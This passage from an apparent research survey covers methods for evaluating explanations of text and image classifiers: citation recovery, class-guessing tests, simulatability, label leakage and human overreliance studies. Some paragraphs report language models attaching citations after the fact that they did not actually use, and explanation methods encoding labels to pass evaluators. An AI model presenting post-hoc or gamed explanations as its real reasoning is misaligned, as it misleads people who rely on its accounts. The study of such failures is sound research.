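1. The researchers choose one evidence passage and delete its number wherever the explanation cites it.
2. An annotator receives the claim, the verdict, the evidence and the altered explanation, with the chosen passage highlighted.
3. The annotator marks every sentence that should cite the passage, or answers that none should.
4. The researchers compare the marked sentences with those that originally cited it.

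Precision is the share of marked sentences that originally cited the passage. Recall is the share of the original citing sentences that the annotator marked. The final score, F1, combines them:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

One claim in the study was that Facebook would donate a dollar each time someone shared a photograph of a sick boy. The highlighted passage explained that Facebook does not donate based on shares. In the paper's illustration, the annotator marks the sentence that had cited this passage, but also a later sentence about how such posts help scammers. Precision is 1/2 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.67.

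Five crowd workers annotated each claim, with one citation hidden in each explanation. Xing and colleagues then gave the same task to language models. The table compares the workers' F1 scores with GPT-4's. People had selected the evidence for the explanation in half of the tests, and the model that wrote the explanation had selected it in the other half.

| Writer of the explanation | People's evidence, scored by workers | People's evidence, scored by GPT-4 | Model's evidence, scored by workers | Model's evidence, scored by GPT-4 |
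|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| LLaMA2 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

The workers' scores varied widely between explanations, with standard deviations of about 0.3 or more, so even GPT-4's explanations often contained citations that readers could not match to their sources.

Xing and colleagues measured the agreement between automatic and human annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like Cohen's kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. GPT-4 reached 0.65, and the other language models scored between 0.51 and 0.59. Two entailment models, networks trained specifically to determine whether one text follows from another, reached only 0.34 and 0.29. The language models received the whole explanation, but the entailment models received each sentence on its own, without the context needed to interpret "such posts".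 All these figures are somewhat inflated because the team pooled the sentences marked by any of the workers and treated all wrong choices as the same answer.

An automatic annotator can also check every citation instead of a sample. When GPT-4 did this, all three writers' explanations scored higher if people had selected the evidence, and Xing and colleagues conclude that human selection improves attribution. However, the crowd workers had rated GPT-4's explanations higher when GPT-4 selected the evidence itself. GPT-4 as the annotator reversed that order even on the same sampled citations, so the conclusion depends on trusting the automatic annotator over the people it was meant to imitate.

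The main figure for whole explanations has a similar weakness. With GPT-4 as the annotator, 31% of GPT-4's explanations were fully attributed when people had selected the evidence, and 9% when GPT-4 had. With GPT-3.5 as the annotator, the same explanations scored 66% and 35%. Part of the gap between 31% and 9% comes from the number of passages, since GPT-4 selected 5.07 on average and people selected 3.16. If passages succeed or fail independently, 31% and 9% correspond to success rates of about 69% and 62% per passage.

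### What each method misses

This invented film review shows where the methods fail: "The plot drags. The acting is not convincing. My brother called it a masterpiece." The table below lists three sentences that an explanation might contain. Its entries are expected results, based on how each method works.

| Sentence in the explanation | Does the review back it? | Word overlap | Embedding similarity | Entailment judgement | Source recovery |
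|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The story is slow." | Yes | Rejects it | Accepts it | Accepts it | Finds the plot sentence |
| "The acting is convincing." | No | Accepts it | Probably accepts it | Rejects it | Finds the acting sentence |
| "The reviewer admired this 'masterpiece'." | No | Accepts the quotation | Probably accepts it | Rejects it | Finds the brother's remark |

Word overlap, which Patil used, misses the paraphrase because "story" and "slow" aren't in the review. It also misses the negation because all four words of "The acting is convincing" are in the review. Paraphrases would have lowered both of Patil's coverage scores, and some of the low IMDB figures may come from reviewers and DeepSeek-R1 using different words for the same opinion.

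Meaning can be matched by embedding similarity or by entailment. Embedding similarity converts each sentence into a list of numbers and measures how closely the lists align. It handles the paraphrase well, but *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) points out that it mainly reflects topic and misses negation. Sentences containing "convincing" and "not convincing" therefore end up close together because they share a topic. For entailment, a trained network or a language model judges whether the review makes the sentence true, which is the right test for all three examples. These judgements can be inaccurate in practice, as the low agreement of Xing and colleagues' entailment models shows.

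Automatic scores also tend to overlook additions that stay on topic. For the bachelor's thesis *Evaluating Faithfulness of LLM Generated Explanations for Claims*, Marinov (2025) added sentences to fact-checking explanations and recomputed four common scores, including one from a small language model acting as judge. Adding three unrelated sentences lowered two of the average scores by 0.22 and 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding three sentences that were related to the claim but unsupported by the evidence lowered one average by 0.08 and slightly raised the other three. Larger judge models may do better, but the weakness matters because a fluent text generator is likely to produce plausible additions.

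Source recovery works for the paraphrase, because a reader can easily match "The story is slow" to "The plot drags". It can fail on the other two examples because readers can match sentences by topic alone. Only one sentence in the review is about acting, so a reader will probably match "The acting is convincing" to it, even though the two disagree. A high F1 shows that readers can tell which source a sentence is about, but only a careful annotator can catch a sentence that misreports its source.

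Recovery can also penalise a sound explanation. If two passages state the same fact, an annotator may choose the one that the explanation didn't cite, and F1 drops even though the explanation is well supported. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) identifies this problem in long documents, where scoring that accepts only one source fails when a fact appears in several places.

Finding the cited passage in the source does not show that the model used it. A model can write its answer first and then attach a passage that fits. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) found that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful in this sense. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) added a control to an existing test and estimated the share at roughly one in seven for questions based on Wikipedia.

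### True quotations that fall short

The brother's "masterpiece" is an extreme case of a real quotation attached to a claim that it doesn't support. Milder cases are common. Zhang and colleagues tested models on 222 questions about four guidelines. A program checked whether each quotation was in the source, and a language model judged whether the quotation supported every part of the claim. Claude-opus-5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. The highest rate of full support was 78.3%, from gpt-5-mini.

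The judgements seem reliable enough to take this gap seriously. On a sample of 70 cases, the kappas between the judge and two human annotators, both authors of the paper, were 0.86 and 0.81. The kappa between the two annotators was 0.85.

In most failures, the claim added details that were not in the quotation. In one example, claude-opus-5 recommended low-dose aspirin "started from 12 weeks' gestation" to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia. The quotation supported the dose and the purpose but not the starting time. Other claims overstated the strength of a recommendation, or applied advice for one group of patients to everyone. Quotations very rarely contradicted the claim outright.

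The missing support was often elsewhere in the guidelines. When a language model searched the sections that claude-opus-5 had read, the share of supported claims rose from 37.1% to 85.1%. A check that compares claims only with their quotations would therefore fail many claims that a check against the whole text would pass.

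## Can people name the predicted class from the explanation alone?

An explanation can quote its input accurately without making clear which class the classifier chose. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni tested for this by showing people only a few fragments of a text and asking them to guess the class.

They trained two convolutional networks, which classify a text by detecting short word sequences in it. One sorted Amazon product reviews into positive and negative. The other sorted abstracts from the preprint server arXiv into computer science, mathematics and physics. They then compared nine ways of choosing the fragments:

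- Two baselines pick single words or short phrases at random.
- LIME picks single words.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the class score back through the network and divides it among the words. One version picks words and another picks phrases of two to four words.
- DeepLIFT does the same with the difference between the class score and the score for a blank input, again in a word version and a phrase version.
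- Grad-CAM-Text, which the authors devised, picks phrases by combining gradients with the strength of the network's phrase detectors.
- The last method trains decision trees to imitate the network's final layers and picks the phrases that the trees relied on.

### Guessing the class from three fragments

For the class-guessing task, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni used 100 texts from each collection, half of them misclassified. They chose only predictions with an output confidence above 0.9, to avoid ambiguous texts. People saw only the top three fragments. The explanation gained 1 point for a correct guess if the person was sure and 0.5 if not, lost the same amounts for a wrong guess, and scored 0 for "no preference".

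Three crowd workers answered each Amazon question, and one graduate or postgraduate in a related subject answered each arXiv question. Across the study's three tasks, 367 people worked on the Amazon reviews and 121 on the arXiv abstracts.

| Method | Amazon, all | Amazon, misclassified | arXiv, all | arXiv, misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Random phrases | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
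| LIME (words) | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| LRP (words) | 0.13 | −0.01 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| LRP (phrases) | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| DeepLIFT (words) | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| DeepLIFT (phrases) | 0.23 | −0.01 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Grad-CAM-Text (phrases) | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Decision trees (phrases) | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.32 |

If everyone had been sure of their answers, LIME's score of 0.69 would mean that about 85% of the guesses were right. The differences between LIME, Grad-CAM-Text and the decision trees were not statistically significant on the Amazon reviews, but LIME was clearly ahead on the abstracts.

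Random phrases scored 0.29 on the abstracts, slightly more than the words selected by LRP and DeepLIFT. This is probably because abstracts are full of technical terms, so almost any phrase helps identify the field. LRP's phrases scored 0.44, only 0.15 more than random phrases. LIME's words scored 0.63 higher than random words in both collections. A class check therefore needs a random baseline with fragments of the same length.

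A guess counted as right if it matched the network's prediction, even when the prediction was wrong. If the network classified a positive review as negative and the fragments led people to guess "negative", the explanation succeeded, because it was meant to explain the network's decision. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni add that a convincing explanation of a mistake can help developers write new training examples to correct it.

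Misclassified texts are also the harder test, because most of the text suggests a class other than the predicted one. When the network is right, any fragment that reveals what the text is about also suggests the predicted class. On the Amazon reviews, the words LRP selected scored 0.26 for correct predictions and −0.01 for wrong ones, so they mostly helped people understand the review rather than identify the network's decision.

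Crowd workers who saw the same three fragments often gave different answers. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.274 when sure and unsure answers counted as different, and 0.371 when only the chosen class mattered. The score for any one explanation is therefore unreliable, although averaging over 100 texts removes much of the noise. Agreement on LIME's words was probably higher than these figures, which cover all nine methods, because random words give people little to agree on. Agreement on the abstracts can't be measured because only one person answered each question.

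### Two harder tasks

Another task tested whether people could tell from explanations which of two networks was worse. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni deliberately trained a second network badly, stopping its training early for the Amazon reviews and using only narrow subtopics for the abstracts. People saw a text that both networks had put in the same class, with each network's evidence highlighted, and chose the network they found more reasonable.

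People could hardly do it. The best method on the Amazon reviews scored 0.07, against 0.02 for both random baselines, and kappa was about 0.05. On the abstracts, LRP's phrases did best at 0.12, but that score came entirely from texts that both networks had classified correctly. LIME, the best method for class guessing, scored −0.02 and 0.03. People tended to prefer whichever explanation had more fragments, and some marked down phrases that ran across the end of a sentence.

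The remaining task used predictions with confidence below 0.7. People saw the predicted class, the probabilities of all classes, and three fragments for the prediction and three against it. They then guessed the true class without reading the text.

| Texts | Amazon, range over the nine methods | arXiv, range over the nine methods |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified | 0.47 to 0.60 | 0.28 to 0.60 |
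| Misclassified | −0.55 to −0.40 | −0.50 to −0.25 |

Every method had a negative score on the misclassified texts, so people usually accepted the network's mistake. Random words produced the same pattern on the Amazon reviews (0.53 and −0.43), so people were probably relying more on the displayed prediction than on the fragments. Overall scores were near zero, and the highest was 0.17, for LRP's phrases on the abstracts.

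There were exceptions. The network gave one computer science abstract a probability of 0.48 for physics and 0.07 for computer science. LRP's evidence for physics included "derive policy gradients", a phrase from machine learning, and the participant confidently chose computer science. The explanation helped the participant because it did not fit the predicted class, and for the same reason it would have failed the class-guessing task.

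### Human guesses and deletion scores

People can also guess the classifier's output while seeing the whole text. Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, highlighted 10 or 20 words in film reviews and in newsgroup posts about Christianity or atheism. Crowd workers guessed what a small neural network had predicted and were told in the instructions that it could be wrong. Nguyen collected 8,100 guesses from 445 workers on the reviews and 7,200 from 406 workers on the posts.

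| Highlighted words | Film reviews, right guesses | Newsgroup posts, right guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 52% | 62% |
| LIME, 500 samples | 80% | 74% |
| LIME, 5,000 samples | 85% | 76% |
| Occlusion | 87% | 74% |
| Gradient | 85% | 79% |

When the highlights were random, workers correctly guessed the classifier's output for only about 57% of the film reviews it had classified correctly. Anyone who read those reviews carefully should have done much better, so many workers probably relied on the highlighted words.

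Nguyen then compared the guesses with two automatic scores based on deleting words in order of importance. The switching point is the share of a text's words that must go before the predicted class changes. The area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, is based on the fall in the predicted class's probability:

AOPC = (1 / (K + 1)) · Σ_{k=1..K} average[ f(x) − f(x without its top k words) ]

Here f is the probability of the predicted class, the average is over texts, and Nguyen set K to 10. A good explanation should have a low switching point and a high AOPC. For the film reviews, the prediction changed after 6% of the words were deleted in the order given by occlusion, compared with 68% in a random order.

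The deletion scores were only loosely related to how well people guessed. On the film reviews, the rank correlation between AOPC and the share of correct guesses was about 0.15 for correctly classified reviews, and 0.29 and 0.37 for the two kinds of error. On newsgroup posts that the network correctly assigned to one of the two classes, the correlation was −0.16, so people tended to guess slightly worse when the highlighted words had more effect on the network's output.

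For example, one post came from the atheism group, but its highlighted words included "thank", "mail", "seminary" and "question", all of which were more common in the Christianity group. Deleting a few of them changed the network's prediction. Workers guessed atheism because the words meant little to them and the post was clearly about atheism.

People also guessed correctly more often when the classifier was more confident. In a regression that accounted for the switching point and for whether the prediction was right, the share of correct guesses was about 10 percentage points higher at an output confidence of 0.9 than at 0.6. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni tested only predictions above 0.9, so their scores are probably higher than the same methods would get on a classifier's ordinary output.

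### The class check as decoding

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, give a definition that doesn't involve people. They call a classifier and its explanation method consistent to the extent that inputs with the same explanation also have the same predicted class. For an input x with explanation e(x) and predicted class f(x),

consistency(x) = P( f(x′) = f(x) | e(x′) = e(x) )

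where x′ is another input drawn at random from those the classifier meets in practice. Averaging over all inputs gives the consistency of the whole system.

Suppose a method explains each of 100 film reviews by highlighting one word, and only three words ever come up.

| Highlighted word | Reviews | Predicted positive | Predicted negative | Consistency | Best guess is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
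| "superb" | 50 | 45 | 5 | 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 | 90% |
| "plot" | 30 | 12 | 18 | 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 | 60% |
| "dull" | 20 | 0 | 20 | 1.00 | 100% |

The overall consistency is 0.5 × 0.82 + 0.3 × 0.52 + 0.2 × 1.00, or about 0.77. This is also the accuracy of a decoder that is given only the highlighted word and predicts each class as often as it occurs with that word. For "superb", it would predict "positive" 90% of the time. A decoder that always predicted the more common class for each word would be right for 83 of the 100 reviews. Dasgupta and colleagues show that the first decoder's error rate is at least as high as the second's and at most twice as high. Here the error rates are 23% and 17%.

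They pair consistency with sufficiency, which covers every input that the explanation fits, including inputs that received a different explanation. Suppose ten of the "dull" reviews also contain the word "superb". Then 60 reviews contain "superb", and the network called 45 of them positive. For a positive review explained by "superb", consistency is 45/50, or 0.90, but sufficiency is 45/60, or 0.75.

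Estimating either score requires explanations that occur more than once. Dasgupta and colleagues tested four ways of highlighting words in film reviews for a linear classifier. The estimated consistency was 0.69 for highlighting the word with the largest weight and 0.37 for always highlighting the first word. With two classes the true value cannot be below 0.5, so the 0.37 must be partly due to words that came up only once, which the estimator counts as zero. No two reviews were identical, so highlighting the entire review got an estimate of 0.0, although its true consistency is 1.0. Written explanations have the same problem, since they rarely repeat word for word.

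A trained model can stand in for the decoder, because it can generalise from similar explanations. In *SELFEXPLAIN*, Rajagopal, Balachandran and colleagues (2021) trained a text classifier to predict the sentiment of a film review from the explanation alone. It was right 90% of the time with the full review and 84% with the most relevant phrases from it. It did better than with the full review when given phrases that the system had retrieved from its training data. These phrases may not appear in the review, so they may fail the evidence check.

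A trained decoder also differs from a human reader, who goes by what words mean. The decoder relies on which explanations have gone with which classes, so it could learn to link "Posting" to atheism in the LIME paper's newsgroup example.

### Explanations that give away the label

The easiest way for an explanation to pass the class check is to name the class. Researchers call it label leakage when an explanation reveals the predicted class without giving evidence for it, as in "This review is negative because the reviewer's opinion is negative."

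Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, tried to separate leaked labels from useful content. They used a language model called T5 as a simulator, which means that it stands in for a person and predicts the classifier's output. The simulator makes three predictions for each example: from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. An explanation counts as leaking if the simulator can name the output from the explanation alone. The score is

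gain = (right with input and explanation) − (right with input alone)

LAS = ½ · (average gain for leaking explanations + average gain for the others)

where "right" is 1 or 0. Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise the simulator's accuracy from 70% to 100%, while the other 10 lower it from 60% to 50%. The plain average gain is 26 percentage points. LAS is (30 − 10)/2, or 10 points, because the two groups count equally.

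Hase and colleagues applied LAS to a classifier that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One text generator wrote its explanations after receiving the classifier's answer. With these explanations, the simulator predicted that answer 99.97% of the time. The generator's LAS was 4.3 points, the same as for explanations written by people. With another generator's explanations, the simulator was 93.7% accurate, but the LAS was −15.8 points because the explanations that did not leak the answer misled the simulator.

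Good explanations often leak too. By the simulator's estimate, 97% of the human explanations for this task gave away the answer, as did about 85% of those for a set of common-sense questions. Hase and colleagues do not regard leaking as a fault in itself. Their leakage test is almost the same as the class check, since both test whether the explanation alone identifies the output. "The cast is superb and the ending moved me to tears" leaks a positive label because it contains good evidence for one, but a class check alone cannot distinguish it from a bare statement of the label.

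Asking people for a general rating doesn't solve the problem. When crowd workers rated explanations on a five-point scale, the best predictor of their ratings was whether the explanation alone gave away the answer. LAS did not correlate well with the ratings.

### Correcting for leakage

Averaging the leaking and non-leaking groups is a weak correction for leakage. *Evaluating Explanations* (2020) objects that it is unclear how this helps when trivial explanations leak the label. If every explanation leaks, one group is empty and LAS is undefined. The paper instead proposes training a student model with explanations and testing it without them, so that no explanation can reveal the answer during the test.

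Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, try to remove the leaked part of each explanation. A small model first learns to predict the answer from the explanation alone, and gradients show which words it relies on. A text generator then rewrites those words to suit each possible answer. Finally, an evaluation model trains on all the versions, with a penalty that pushes it to ignore whatever changes between them. The score is the average of

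log p(answer | question, explanation) − log p(answer | question)

Jiang and colleagues tested this on yes/no questions, such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The human explanation gave relevant facts, including that people can ride horses. They compared the human explanation with the same facts followed by the answer, a sentence that merged the question with its answer, and the answer alone. The table also includes RQ, which is the gain in accuracy without any correction, and *REV* (2022), which measures what an explanation adds to a sentence that only restates the question and answer.

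| Score | Facts | Facts and answer | Question restated with answer | Answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RQ | 0.138 | 0.406 | 0.376 | 0.406 |
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |

Only RORA put the two explanations containing facts first. It also ranked explanations from four language models in the same order as human raters, but so did the uncorrected RQ. The correction therefore made a difference for deliberately leaky explanations, but its effect was less clear for those that language models normally write. RORA measures support for the correct answer, so using it to check whether an explanation identifies the predicted class would mean replacing that answer with the classifier's prediction.

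Highlighted words can also leak the class, even though they all come from the input. A method could highlight the first word of every positive review and the last word of every negative one, and a decoder that learned this code would always identify the class correctly. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) shows that methods trained to select words can develop such codes. It proposes EVAL-X, a separate model that learns to predict the class from any subset of the input and so never learns the code.

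EVAL-X can be fooled, however. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) selected words purely by how strongly they are associated with the label to be signalled. From ten such words per film review, EVAL-X recovered the label 83.7% of the time, high enough for the selection to escape detection. These words do indicate the class, but they need not be the ones the classifier used. Sun takes the precaution of scoring only explanations made of input features, on the grounds that they contain no additional information, but this result weakens that precaution because the choice of features can itself reveal the label.

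Numerical concept scores can leak information about the class. A concept such as "has wings" should not help to tell bird species apart, so if a classifier can identify the species from that concept's score, the score must contain information beyond the concept itself. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) measures this leakage by adding concepts one at a time, starting with those least related to the label, and comparing the accuracy from the learned scores with the accuracy from the true concept values. Leakage is the average amount by which the first accuracy exceeds the second.

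### Predicting outputs from explanations in 2025 and 2026

Many recent experiments measure how much an explanation improves someone's predictions. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), participants classified beer reviews and news items themselves, then used an explanation to predict the model's output. The researchers chose texts on which every model was 80–90% accurate. A participant who ignored the explanation and classified every text correctly would have matched the model 80–90% of the time, which leaves little room for an explanation to help.

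Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, reduced this problem by using equal numbers of right and wrong predictions. The simulators were four open language models with up to 15 billion parameters. They received examples of a classifier's predictions with explanations, then predicted its output for new texts without explanations. A simulator that always gave the correct label would score 0.5.

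On several datasets, simulators scored above 0.7 when they had only a description of the task and the class names. To score that high, they must have repeated at least 40% of the classifier's errors, probably because the same texts confuse both. Adding explanations changed the scores little. For one set of occupations, a method that described the "dentist" class with words like "Scholarship" and "Professor" scored 0.712, the same as one that used "Dentistry" and "teeth". Explanations helped most when the classes were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance.

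Hiding the class names behind labels such as "Class_0" stops a simulator from solving the task itself. But Poché and colleagues found that a dummy method that explained each class only by giving its real name beat every other concept-based method. The dummy revealed which label stood for which class, but nothing about how the classifier worked. They recommend including a dummy like this in every such test and using more of the classifier's errors. Larger simulators, or ones that reason before answering, might make better use of explanations.

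Testing predictions on a changed input also limits leakage, because the original answer may no longer be right. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, one language model answers a question and explains its answer, and another predicts the first model's answer to a related question. The explanations improved the predictions for every model tested. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses a similar test and finds that plain template sentences quoting the most important sentence of the input helped more than other explanations built from attributions. It concludes that the information in an explanation matters more than its fluency.

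In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether people predict better when explanations are more accurate. They simulated a classifier for line graphs, so they knew exactly which stretch of each graph determined the class. Each of 200 participants saw highlights that overlapped with this stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants made 20 practice predictions with feedback and then 20 without.

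Participants in Baer and colleagues' study predicted less accurately at 70% and 55% overlap than at 100%. Accuracy was no lower at 55% than at 70%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with perfect highlights, only some participants did much better than chance. Some accurate participants described the wrong pattern when asked what the classifier had used.

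## Does a recognisable explanation help people catch wrong predictions?

Suppose a reviewer calls a film "a superb cure for insomnia", and a classifier labels the review positive and highlights "superb". Anyone who sees only the highlighted word will guess "positive", so the explanation passes the class check. It also passes the evidence check, because the word is in the review. The label is wrong, but the highlight gives a hurried reader a reason to accept it.

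Experiments on this problem need two numbers: a, the share of right predictions that people accept, and b, the share of wrong predictions that they accept. An explanation helps people tell right from wrong only if it widens the gap between a and b. If it raises both equally, it just makes people more trusting, although this can look like an improvement. When a classifier is right with probability q, the share of correct judgements is

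q · a + (1 − q) · (1 − b)

Adding 0.1 to both a and b raises this share by 8 percentage points if the classifier is right 90% of the time, but leaves it unchanged if the classifier is right half the time.

### One explanation or four

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022), in *HIVE*, ran 19 small studies with 50 crowd workers each, 950 in total. They tested four ways of explaining image classifications:

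- Grad-CAM produces a heatmap of the regions that contributed most to a class.
- BagNet is a classifier that adds up evidence from small regions, and its heatmap shows how much each region contributed.
- ProtoPNet matches parts of the image to prototypes, which are patches of training images that it has learned to associate with a class.
- ProtoTree looks for one prototype at each branch of a decision tree until it reaches a class.

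In the agreement task, people saw a photograph with the explanation for one prediction and rated how confident they were that the prediction was right. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four classes and chose the class they thought was correct, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Kim and colleagues used ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and the CUB bird photographs, which they chose because few people can identify the species unaided. They hid the class names so that people had to rely on the explanations.

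| Method and photographs | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Correct class chosen, prediction right | Correct class chosen, prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% | – |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% | – |
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% | 51.2% | 30.0% |
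| BagNet, ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% | 38.4% | 26.0% |

People accepted more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias. They had no control group without explanations, because the class names were hidden and such a group would have had nothing to judge. Some of the acceptance may instead come from a general expectation that classifiers are usually right.

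That expectation matters less in the distinction task, where people choose between explanations. Grad-CAM did best on the birds when the network was right, but when the network was wrong, people found the correct species about as often as they would have by guessing.

Kim and colleagues also asked people which of four classes the network had predicted. When the network was wrong about a bird, people who saw Grad-CAM's heatmaps identified its prediction 53.6% of the time, about twice as often as they identified the correct species. The heatmaps therefore did fairly well at showing what the network had predicted, but they did not help people find the right answer.

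People still valued the explanations. They said a classifier without explanations would have to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate before they preferred it for low-risk uses, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones.

*Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) repeated both tasks in a small pilot with newer methods and 33 participants. One method, IsoPartFormer, divides a bird into parts, matches them to an example of the predicted species, and gives each part's contribution as a percentage. In the distinction task, participants chose the classifier's predicted class in 51.5% of trials with IsoPartFormer and 38.4% with Grad-CAM.

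The order reversed when people judged whether a prediction was right. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of right predictions people accepted and the share of wrong ones they rejected, so guessing gives 50%. It was 53.4% for IsoPartFormer and 64.6% for Grad-CAM. The confidence intervals overlap, so the reversal could be chance, but it is what one would expect if recognising a prediction and spotting an error are different skills.

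### Learning to predict the classifier

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) argue in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* that HIVE compares methods unfairly because it simplified some of the more complex explanations. Their own test removes the explanation before people predict, so that it cannot reveal the class.

In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's predictions and heatmaps, then predicted its output for seven new images without heatmaps. One control group trained without heatmaps, and another trained with heatmaps of visually striking regions, which were unrelated to the classifier. The utility score is the accuracy of people trained with a method's heatmaps divided by the accuracy of the group trained without heatmaps, combined over the three rounds. A score above 1 means that the heatmaps helped.

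Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people and tested six attribution methods on three pairs of classes. One network separated huskies from wolves mainly by the background, such as snow or grass. Another separated two families of leaves that non-experts find hard to tell apart. A third often confused kit foxes with red foxes. For the two animal pairs, half of the predictions were wrong, so someone who always named the animal correctly would score 50%.

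| Classes | Accuracy without heatmaps, by round | Accuracy with the best method, by round | Utility of the six methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 55.7%, 66.2%, 62.9% | 77.6%, 85.7%, 84.1% (Grad-CAM) | 1.06 to 1.34 |
| Two leaf families | 70.1%, 76.8%, 78.6% | 83.2%, 88.7%, 82.4% (plain gradients) | 1.05 to 1.13 |
| Kit fox or red fox | 58.8%, 62.2%, 58.8% | 61.7%, 60.2%, 58.2% (plain gradients) | 0.90 to 1.00 |

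Three methods gave a statistically significant benefit for the huskies and wolves, and three for the leaves. Only SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, did so for both. No method helped with the foxes.

Colin and colleagues then compared utility with a common automatic measure of faithfulness, a deletion score like AOPC that removes pixels instead of words. The two were only weakly related, possibly inversely. Some of the methods with the best faithfulness scores were among the least useful to people. Faithfulness may still help readers, because the methods also differed in appearance and complexity, which Baer and colleagues point out could have hidden its effect. When Baer and colleagues varied only the accuracy of the highlights, large errors made people's predictions worse.

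A better explanation for the failure on the foxes may be that heatmaps show where the evidence is but not what it is. When a heatmap highlights the snow behind a wolf, people can easily recognise the snow as the clue, but when it highlights a fox's ears, they can't tell whether the network used the ears' size, shape or colour. Colin and colleagues found that utility fell as the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. But they had only three pairs of classes, so other differences between the pairs could also explain this.

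Their results support using heatmaps to discover that a classifier has learned a shortcut, which is a judgement about the classifier as a whole. In medicine, the task that matters is often a different one, deciding whether a particular prediction is wrong.

### Accurate explanations of wrong advice

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) studied that task with 85 doctors and medical students who had training in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays. For each one, an AI system suggested a finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant decided whether it was absent, possibly present or definitely present. The suggestion came alone for 20 X-rays, with a Grad-CAM heatmap for 20, with a written explanation for 20, and with both for the other 20.

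The researchers selected cases so that 70% of the suggestions were right. Three radiologists rated how much of the information in each explanation was clinically correct, on a scale from 1 to 7. This rating is close to an evidence check and is separate from whether the suggestion was right, since an explanation can describe a real shadow on the lung but attribute it to the wrong disease.

The four conditions did not differ significantly when averaged over all cases, but more accurate explanations helped people when the suggestion was right and misled them when it was wrong. The most dangerous combination was a wrong suggestion with a highly rated explanation, which participants were 10.1 percentage points more likely to agree with than a wrong suggestion with no explanation.

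Inaccurate explanations could help for the same reason. In one case the system wrongly suggested a collapsed area of lung, and its poor explanations helped clinicians notice the mistake. When the quality of the explanation matched that of the suggestion, text and heatmap together made people 6.3 points more accurate than no explanation (another passage in the paper gives 4.3). When the two did not match, heatmaps alone made people 4.9 points less accurate.

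Text alone caused the most overreliance. When the suggestion was wrong, participants were 7.3 points less accurate with text alone than with text and a heatmap. They also believed the system with heatmaps was on average 17% less accurate than the one with text, although both used the same classifier. The text generator had learned from radiology reports, so its sentences conveyed the reports' degree of certainty as well as their evidence (see "Do written explanations sound as sure as the model is?").

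Kayser and colleagues rated real explanations instead of altering them, so the wrong suggestions with accurate explanations may have come from X-rays that were harder to judge. This is less likely to have caused the result because their statistical model accounts for the difficulty of each image, and other participants judged the same images without explanations.

### When people can already see the confidence

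An explanation may look useful only because people had little other information. Showing everyone the classifier's confidence score is a stricter test, because the explanation then has to help people more than the score alone does.

Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP*, ran this test with people who had legal or administrative training. Participants had up to seven minutes to decide whether a confidentiality agreement supported a statement, contradicted it or did not address it. They could reveal a language model's prediction and confidence before answering. One group then saw the agreement again, with the words that most influenced the model highlighted, and could change their answers.

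| Information available | People right when the model was right | People right when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | 84.2% | 26.9% |
| Prediction, confidence and highlights | 87.0% | 14.8% |
| Prediction, confidence and influential training examples | 86.3% | 15.4% |

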